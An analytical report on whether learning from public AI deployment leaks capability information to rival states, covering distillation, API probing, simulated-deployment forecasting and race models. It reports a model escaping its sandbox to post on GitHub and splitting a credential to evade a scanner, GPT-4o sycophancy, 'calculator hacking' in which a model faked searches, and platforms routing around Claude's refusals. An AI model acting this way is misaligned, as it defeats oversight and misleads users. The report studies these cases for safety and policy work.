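# Does learning through public deployment hand capability information to rival states?

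## How releasing an AI model can inform a rival

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to the public. OpenAI in particular has argued that releasing successive models to users, a practice called iterative deployment, makes later models safer because the developer learns from each release. Users bring purposes, documents and bad intentions that the company's own testers had not imagined, and the developer learns what to fix from the resulting failures and abuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that a large group of experts wrote for governments, calls this tracking of a model in use "post-deployment monitoring".

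A competitor can train its own model on a released model's answers, test the service to find out how it works, read the results that the developer publishes, or watch what customers manage to do with the model. In 2026 Anthropic and then the US government accused Chinese AI companies of training on American models' answers on a large scale. The worry behind the accusations is that a developer cannot learn about safety from a release without also informing its rivals. How far that holds depends on what the release reveals and what the rival would have had anyway.

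### What leaves the developer's hands

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts, and the software that runs them. In an ordinary commercial release, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls. People use the model through an app, while businesses more often use the API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company opened Fable 5 to general use on June 9, 2026 through its own API and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers the model either on a service that keeps customers' data inside Amazon's infrastructure or on a platform that Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for (AWS, 2026). The difference matters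 because whoever runs the service is best placed to see the traffic, including failures worth learning from and signs of copying.

When a customer uses a model to repair a large software project, the customer receives edited files, the commands the model requested, and its explanations. The customer does not receive the weights or, usually, the reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Fable 5 is close to this kind of model. Outlook Respawn's *Claude Fable 5 Brings Mythos AI to Public Users* reports that the payments company Stripe used it to migrate a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, a job that Stripe thought would take a team more than two months. Fable 5's API never returns the raw reasoning trace, and it returns a summary only on request. *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the launch, reports that Anthropic also withheld the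 number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and the training methods.

Developers learn about safety from the requests that users send to a model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company retains Fable 5 data for 30 days and does not offer a no-retention option. Developers cannot take back the answers that the model has sent to users. They can close a suspicious account, but it is harder to stop someone from buying other people's conversations with the model from third parties, a route that Martindale (2026) points to in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

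Selling access in this way is a middle position. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are towards the open end. A rival then has the model itself, so leakage is greatest, and the developer learns less because it cannot see most of what users do with the model. Restricted release, which limits a model to vetted users or the developer's own staff, is towards the closed end. A developer can release one model at two levels at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations must apply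 for Mythos.

### Skill, know-how and awareness

A rival that studies the software-repair model might gain the skill itself, in the form of its own model that can repair large projects. It might gain know-how about what data the developer used, how it built practice tasks, and which stages of training mattered and which were dead ends. Or it might gain only awareness, meaning it knows that a machine can do this job and how well.

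In practice, a company can have one of these without the others. It can copy the skill without knowing how to produce the next improvement, or be fully aware of the skill but lack the computing power to act on it. Capability information here means knowledge of what a model can do, how well, and by what general method. That includes awareness and the coarsest part of know-how but not the skill itself, so counting copied answers is a poor way to measure it.

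The best-studied historical case suggests that awareness is not the least important of the three. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traced how other organisations came to build models like GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. Computing power was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Publicity about GPT-3's capabilities sped rivals up the most, ahead of donated computing power and free software tools. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and machines, but they seem to have lacked the insight that such models were so useful and that making them larger would bring such predictable gains.

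GPT-3 drew more attention after people with access to OpenAI's API began showing on Twitter what it could do than when the research paper came out, according to *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), a companion piece to the same study. Cottier's best guess is that knowing of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval from one month to eighteen. This is one researcher's judgement, and Cottier could not separate the effect of the paper from that of the demonstrations or of insider knowledge. In 2020, many laboratories also doubted that making models larger would work. Few doubt it now, so news that a larger model is better is probably much less useful to a rival than it was then. News that a model can do a particular kind of task, such as repairing a project of millions of lines of code without supervision, may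 still redirect a rival's effort.

### The four channels

Each way of learning from a released model carries a different mixture.

| Channel | Skill | Know-how | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Yes, its main yield | Little | Some |
| API probing | Not directly | Some, by inference | Yes, in fine detail |
| Published evaluations | No | Some, mostly about testing | Yes, its main yield |
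| Observed product behaviour | Only if someone keeps full logs to train on | Some, mostly about product design | Yes |

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. To copy the repair skill, a rival would gather thousands of broken software projects, each with tests that show whether a repair works. It would send them to the teacher and record the files the teacher opened, the changes it made and the commands it ran. The rival would discard the attempts that failed the tests and use the rest for supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the student learns to reproduce example answers. If this goes well, the student can then repair projects it has never seen, and the rival does not have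 to find out how the teacher acquired the skill.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that "distillation" once had a narrower meaning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and in the original technique a student model learned to match all of the teacher model's probabilities. Commercial APIs do not expose enough information for this, because they give a rival the teacher's output but little about the probabilities of the alternatives. The same essay reports that a given teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so copying well is itself a research problem.

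Training on another model's outputs has a further limit, because the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for good ones. The student has to generate these attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power, and Interconnects argues that another model's text cannot replace them. Anthropic describes a partial way round this, in which the rival uses the teacher to produce practice tasks or grade answers. The rival must still know how to run the training and do it itself.

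Buyers can get around regional limits on sales. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but a buyer there can use a transfer station, a grey-market relay that resells access to a model and hides the user's identity. A joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, issued in September 2026 by three US government agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI), lists other routes, including cloud providers, services that offer many models through one interface, and premium subscriptions shared by whole teams. Developers have also begun to build obstacles into their products. Fable 5 redirects certain requests that look like distillation to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

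Probing uses the same interface to learn about the model. Researchers use the term "model extraction" for recovering a hidden model's behaviour or internal properties by querying it. In its broad sense that term includes distillation, so this report uses "probing" only for the search for information. A rival might submit the same damaged software project at ten thousand lines of code, then a hundred thousand, then a million, and note where the repairs begin to fail, how long each takes and what it costs. It might then guess from the pattern how the system works inside. Features meant for honest customers also help a little. When Fable 5 declines a request, the API reports which of its safety filters was responsible. A software company needs that information to fix its own product, but anyone else can use it to build a rough picture of the defences.

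A rival can read published evaluations without an account. The main source is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, abilities and risks. Launch announcements provide more information. For example, Anthropic advertises on its page for Fable 5.2 that the model helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Outside groups then make the results comparable, as the research group Epoch AI does by merging many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A rival can learn from a score that the result is attainable and, if the developer describes the test closely enough, build the same test and train towards it, though it cannot build a repair model from the score itself. Publishing results also does not depend closely on release, since a developer can publish results for a model that nobody outside may use, or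 release a model and publish very little.

Anyone can observe a released product's behaviour by watching it work. A coding product may show whether the model runs the tests before it edits, how it divides a large job among several copies of itself, and when it stops to ask a question. These details hint more at the design of the software around the model than at the model's training. Customers also add their own reports, as Stripe did. A complete log of a code-repair session can also be used as a training example, so observing a product is hard to separate from distillation.

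### Companies, states and leaks that need no release

So far the rival has been a company that wants a product people will use, whereas a state mainly wants tools for its military and intelligence services and a sound estimate of what its adversaries can do. For a copied skill to serve a state, a company has to train the student model successfully, a government body has to obtain it, and that body has to use it for something it could not have done with other models. Each step can fail. Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories can feed distilled capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, but this warning does not document a transfer. The three US agencies write that the Chinese companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness", but a government that knows of a campaign has not necessarily ordered it or received anything from it.

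A student model with open weights makes the path much shorter, since any country's intelligence services can download it without asking the company. Officials in Beijing or Paris can also learn about a model without a company as an intermediary, by reading its system card on the day it appears.

Some leaks would occur even if the developer never released the model. Thieves could take the weights, which would give a rival the whole skill without any training. A rival could also hire the engineers who built the repair model, and gain much of their know-how, or learn from published papers. Rethink Priorities left staff leaks and espionage out of its study because neither seemed to have mattered in the spread of GPT-3-like models up to 2022, which is weak evidence about 2026, when the models are worth far more. These leaks are not entirely separate from deployment, since running a model in several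 companies' data centres may give a thief more places to try. Analysts still have to try to separate them from leaks caused by deployment. If a Chinese model matches an American one at software repair six months later, distillation, a new employee, a paper or the Chinese company's own research could explain it, and the dates alone will not be enough to identify the cause.

### What a fair comparison needs

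The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The benefit needs the same subtraction. Write S for the safety learning and L for the leakage under each policy. On these grounds alone, a wide release beats a narrower one only if

S(wide) − S(narrow) > L(wide) − L(narrow).

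Suppose, with invented numbers, that opening the repair model to everyone would reveal fifty serious kinds of failure, and that two hundred vetted firms would have found forty of them. The added benefit of the wide release is then the other ten. Similarly, if rivals could have learned most of the skill from some other company's model, the added harm is only what they could not have learned there. Nobody has a common unit for the two sides of the inequality, so it cannot be used to calculate an answer. It does rule out the common mistake of weighing everything learned from users against everything a rival ever copied.

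Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, developed much of this reasoning for a related problem, whether publishing AI research helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent misuse. They ask whether an attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether it can absorb and apply it. The actors who gain most are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it alone. As Interconnects describes them, the leading Chinese laboratories fit this description fairly well, with excellent systems for reinforcement learning but too few chips. However, Shevlane and Dafoe explicitly excluded structural dangers such as military instability, so applying their framework to rival states stretches it.

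Developers often reason that if they hold back, a competitor will release something similar within weeks, so their own release adds almost nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this consideration from the baseline and have each researcher ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. When several comparable models are on sale, nearly every release looks harmless if each company is judged separately, but the same releases may account for most of what rivals learn if they are judged as a policy for all American developers. Both ways of judging are legitimate, and people who disagree about leakage are sometimes using different ones.

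To judge the benefits of disclosure, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have found the problem by themselves, whether a fix exists, and how easily it spreads. Fixes to hosted models spread easily because the developer can change the service for everyone at once. They also insist on comparing all the ways to disclose, which for a frontier model include hiding reasoning traces, verifying customers, delaying the API and publishing fewer test details. Interconnects raises a more drastic option, restricting the best models to the developer's own products, but doubts that any leading laboratory will soon risk giving up its API. People could then still ask for software repairs inside the developer's app, and its safety staff would still learn of failures there. Harvesting answers in bulk would probably be harder, and much of the burden would fall on businesses that build their own products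 on the API.

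## What developers learned about safety from models in use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, makes the case for iterative deployment. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. Earlier models would then teach developers little about AGI, and developers could practice for it only by treating weak systems more cautiously than seemed necessary. OpenAI now regards AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the next system will resemble the current one, so developers can learn how to make it safe from how the current one behaves in use. OpenAI adds that release gives society time to adapt, and concludes that on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

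The argument assumes that progress is gradual enough for lessons from one model to carry over to the next, and for the current model's failures to be mild enough to tolerate while people learn from them. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive", and it says that if risks grow too large it may limit a model to trusted users, confine it to controlled settings, or release only the tools that the model has built. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was less sure that these conditions hold. He says in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ little, and that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a great deal from their predecessors.

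The argument also doesn't establish how many people need access. A developer can learn from watching fifty employees, two hundred firms or half a billion members of the public use its model. To find out which of these groups was needed to reveal each failure, one has to look at the published cases.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI cites GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, as an example of its older thinking. It at first declined to release the full model because it feared misuse. The company says it expected a sudden jump to AGI at the time and treated weak systems with outsized caution. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the discussions about the release, rejected this account. He wrote that the release "was 100% consistent and foreshadowed" the current philosophy, since OpenAI had put the model out in increments and shared lessons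 at each step. He said none of the caution was based on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly.

The record of the release mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019 and one with 355 million in May, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which Brundage co-wrote and which is quoted in *Staged release*, an essay on how laboratories might widen access in steps. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out months later. By then OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already available and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to the newsletter item *How to Share Dangerous AI*. The report explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits. What people inside the company believed about AGI in 2019 is harder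 to check, because the only evidence is the conflicting accounts of Brundage and OpenAI.

Brundage cared more about the burden of proof than about the history. If OpenAI treats its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, people who raise concerns about a later model will look alarmist unless they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts iterative deployment for now but similarly objects that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that deploying in steps is worthwhile only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop. thezvi also distinguishes closed deployment, where the developer can still switch the model off, from open deployment, where it cannot. GPT-2's release had elements of both. Anyone could keep the weights of each size once they were out, but OpenAI could still choose whether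 to release the next size up.

If GPT-2's release counts as iterative deployment, the practice includes holding back the strongest model while learning from weaker ones. The argument from gradual progress is not enough to justify releasing each new model to everyone.

### Failures that employees found first

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case that, in the company's view, reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The case involved a model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model and monitored that use.

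One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for one of the training settings. It was told to post the result only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit through the public code site GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that should have prevented it from posting there. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one searched for an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its entry on GitHub.

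In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to fetch them from the scoring system. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole credential. The model stated in both its comments to the user and its reasoning trace that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

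OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models retained instructions less well over long sessions, and trained this model to do better. It also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each step could look acceptable by itself. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access. It rated everything the safeguards missed as low in severity, including an episode in which the model tried, without good reason, to log in to other employees' computing containers. OpenAI published no counts, and the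 replay was a fairly easy test because the same incidents had shaped the safeguards.

These problems came to light without any customer using the model. Both of the main incidents happened on scored tasks, and OpenAI describes the speedrun as an internal evaluation, so better-designed tests might have exposed the problem even before staff began using the model for their work. A public launch would have shown how the model behaved on many more kinds of computer system, but it would also have put a model that breaks out of its sandbox on customers' machines. The incidents are good evidence for starting with a small, monitored group, which is also how OpenAI presents them, and they somewhat weaken the argument for learning through public deployment.

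The speedrun incident also leaked a little know-how, though internal use leaks much less than public release does. OpenAI closed the GitHub entry quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest, so a small training improvement passed from an unreleased OpenAI model to a competitor's model.

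### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to detect because many users enjoy it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday, April 27 that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

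OpenAI trains such models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. On that assessment, user feedback helped cause the problem, although OpenAI also needed users to reveal it.

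OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch. Its automated tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went by the users' reactions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

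A larger A/B test would only have confirmed more precisely that people liked being flattered. The testers, a much smaller group, came closer to the truth because they were judging the model's manner rather than their own satisfaction. OpenAI's remedies can also work at a modest scale. It added tests for sycophancy, allowed concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when the metrics look good, and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback before release.

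Wide use taught OpenAI how many people turn to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company writes it had not seen as much a year earlier. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and a few hundred volunteers would not have shown the full range of what so many people ask. But OpenAI could have learned this from conversations with the old version, without releasing the faulty one to everybody.

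### Misuse by outsiders

Developers will not learn how spies, fraudsters and propagandists use their models by watching employees use them. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, almost none of which internal use could have revealed.

One actor, whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. When they had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Defenders have long relied on each new detection slowing attackers down, and Anthropic learned from this case that AI could remove much of that delay. A laboratory test could show that a model is able to rewrite malware, but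 not that a serious attacker had built the whole cycle and was using it.

Anthropic found a pro-Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia through its own detection systems. In May 2026 an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application, which proposed work at a military research institute to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The blocked request led investigators to a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries that Anthropic does not serve.

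Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developers then changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic learned a good deal about how its defences fail, mostly that they only delay a determined user.

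In other biology cases, two researchers used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, work that could produce either medicines or poisons, and Anthropic's filter let most of it through. The company had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons, and no filter can reliably determine an expert's intent from technical questions. Seeing these uses of a widely available model led Anthropic to conclude that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

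Anthropic describes what it found in much more detail than what it changed in response. It typically reports that it banned the accounts, used the findings to improve its safeguards and shared them with partners. Sometimes it also reports building automatic detection based on an operation's habits. Anthropic has good reason to be vague about its changes, since details would help the next attacker, but this makes the improvements harder for outsiders to verify than the discoveries.

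Learning all this certainly required access beyond the company's own staff. A programme limited to vetted firms would still have revealed some of it, because attackers steal credentials from legitimate customers. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations entirely on stolen API keys. A Russian-speaking criminal tried unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model by breaking into an AI vendor's testing system and attacking about thirty AI companies in four days. Vetting would probably have excluded less skilled users, such as a man in rural Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news, and so prevented the harm he did with Claude. Some of what developers learn about misuse from wide release is how to manage dangers that wide release creates, and this knowledge is worth less to a developer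 that could choose not to create them.

A company may also be able to learn much about its adversaries from models less capable than its newest one. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, every case in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. The evidence is not strong, because Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and its stronger safeguards may have led attackers to use other models. A more capable model could also attract kinds of misuse that a company would never see with a weaker one.

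Open access exposed models to copying by laboratories in a rival state. In the same months, Anthropic detected campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, all against generally available models. But Anthropic also gained information from its users. A user in China who claimed to edit an internal defence publication spent dozens of sessions asking Claude about American microwave weapons and their suppliers, to brief senior officials. From those questions, Anthropic could see what the officials' analysts were trying to find out. Anthropic argues that AI companies now see threats that governments cannot, and it shares such findings with the authorities. This is a benefit of serving the public, although it is closer to intelligence gathering than to making a model safer.

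### What published cases leave out

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its cases are not typical misuse and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI published an account of its long-running model and concluded that the experience had supported its policy. Both companies have reasons to keep quiet about a failure they noticed late or could not fix, and no obvious reason to write up a release that taught them nothing.

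The case reports also don't show what a narrower release would have revealed. OpenAI did not run a separate trial of the April 2025 update with ten thousand attentive volunteers, so there is no way to know whether such a group would have caught the problem by Sunday. Section 1 defined the value of a wide release as S(wide) − S(narrow), and the case reports give examples of S(wide) only. A simple record of how each serious failure was found would help more than further case reports. It would show whether the company's tests, its staff, its first outside users or the general public exposed the failure. Developers probably have most of this information.

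### Forecasting failures from recorded conversations

OpenAI has come close to making the missing comparison, between what it learned from a release and what it could have learned beforehand. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. The share of bad answers was their forecast for the released model. After release, they graded real traffic the same way and compared the results with the forecast. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

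OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports how well simulated deployment forecast the rates at which new models misbehaved. When the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time across all 20 categories. In the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that had provoked failures before, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%, barely better than chance. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15.

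Replayed conversations also avoid the problem that models can often tell when they are being tested. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, but it correctly identified nearly all of the conventional tests.

The method has had one important success in detecting a failure that nobody had been looking for. GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI named "calculator hacking". This was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. A simulated release would have revealed it in advance, but they established this only afterwards, and the habit was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the method forecast calculator hacking at 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real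 rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers can probably fix.

Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model gave forecasts that were, on average, as good as the simulation's. The simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, but it did better where the rate had actually changed, beating the assumption in 8 of 11 such categories. These are the categories that matter for a decision to release, but a developer does not know beforehand which they are.

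The study gives developers less safety reason to release each new model to everyone, at least for ordinary failures in conversation, because the previous model's logs already contain much of what they would learn. The logs don't have to be recent or private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. In the main study's comparison, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat, a modest loss for data two or three years old.

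The old conversations were much less useful for failures involving agents, where a model uses tools and works through many steps. Errors in those categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. OpenAI has therefore begun to replay about 120,000 of its own employees' coding sessions, with a second model imitating the responses of files, networks and other tools. When the second model had enough information about the original setting, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

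The method still depends on conversations with users. A developer that stopped serving the public would have to work from increasingly old logs, which would go out of date fastest for agents, where the models are changing most. Users also change what they ask when a model can do more. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do, and Trager raised the same doubt about the wider argument. Their ChatGPT data left out business accounts and the API, so the forecasts provide little evidence about failures in customers' own software. Replayed conversations also cannot include attacks that attackers have yet to think of.

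### How many conversations a rare failure takes

Some failures are too rare for any of these methods unless the number of conversations is very large. Suppose that a failure appears in any one conversation with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* conversations all pass without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one appearance is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*.

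| Failure appears once in | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance in a test of 10,000 | Chance in 1 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% | Almost certain |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 10% | Almost certain |
| 1 million | 3 million | 1% | 63% |
| 10 million | 30 million | 0.1% | 10% |

A test of 10,000 items is large by the standards of the field, but it has about a 1% chance of showing a one-in-a-million failure. Simulation can detect rarer failures than a test of that size can, but OpenAI does not expect its simulation method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

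Much of what the public adds is speed, though these figures seem to strongly favor public release. If two hundred vetted firms each held 500 conversations a day with a model, they would reach 3 million in a month. ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users of spring 2025, with one conversation each per week, would reach 3 million in about an hour. Public release would therefore reveal a one-in-a-million failure a month sooner, but it would also make the failure happen more often. OpenAI needed about four days from the end of the GPT-4o rollout to the end of the rollback. In four days, such a failure would occur about 285 times among the public and probably not at all among the vetted firms. Faster discovery is plainly worth those extra occurrences if the failure is a mild annoyance, but it is hard to see how it could be if the failure could kill someone.

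The calculation assumes that *p* is the same for everybody, but it often varies. A failure that occurs only when a person in acute distress talks to the model late at night may have zero probability among two hundred software firms, so no number of their conversations would reveal it. This is the strongest argument for a wide release, and it depends more on the variety of users than on their number. Testers can also raise *p* well above its everyday level by choosing situations in which they expect trouble. If they guess correctly, a test of 10,000 items is much better at finding failures than the table implies.

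Someone must also notice the failure. If users or monitors recognise only one occurrence in a hundred, the developer needs about 300 million conversations to be 95% sure of learning about a one-in-a-million failure. False alarms make this harder. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand will produce 3,000 false alarms in 3 million conversations, along with perhaps three real cases.

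Some harm does not appear in any single conversation. Anthropic's threat report describes a studio in China that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing product, and no individual exchange showed the deception or the charges to customers. Anthropic had many examples, since Claude sent about 2.36 million messages for the studio in that time. Anthropic often catches accounts of this kind through their connections to known reseller networks, and it lists retaining some data as one of the conditions for finding misuse at all. The chikungunya platform had sent its traffic through a service that retained no data.

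## Theory: what happens when rivals know each other's capabilities

A foreign laboratory that reads a system card and copies nothing learns about a rival's capabilities without improving its own. This could still be dangerous, because what competitors know about their positions in a race can change how much risk they take. Game theorists have studied this effect with simple mathematical models of races. In these models, the competitors' abilities stay fixed and only their knowledge of each other varies, so any change in the danger comes from that knowledge.

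### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the race that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

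A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The number *e* measures enmity: at 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Abandoning all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. This can overcome any difference in capability when μ is 1, but fewer than half of the possible differences between two teams when μ is 4.

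The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. The results for two teams in each of the three cases are as follows.

- **No information.** Teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, so they all choose the same safety level. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. It costs ε/2, since the team wins half the time and its AI is then less safe. The two balance at *s* = μ/(2*e*), or 1 if that is larger than 1.
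- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability and chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), again up to 1. Strong teams can afford precautions and weak teams gamble.
- **Public information.** Everyone knows everything. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by going just below *s* − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when *s* is Δ/*e* or less, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, up to 1.

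Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2. If capabilities are private, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins with a 25% chance of disaster. If they are public, the leader knows that its rival could drop every precaution and score 1.3. It has to match that score, so it cuts its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the rival's capability were only 0.3, a leader that knew this could choose complete safety instead of the 0.75 it would choose without knowing.

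Learning the rival's position therefore makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. To find the overall effect, one has to average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
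| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

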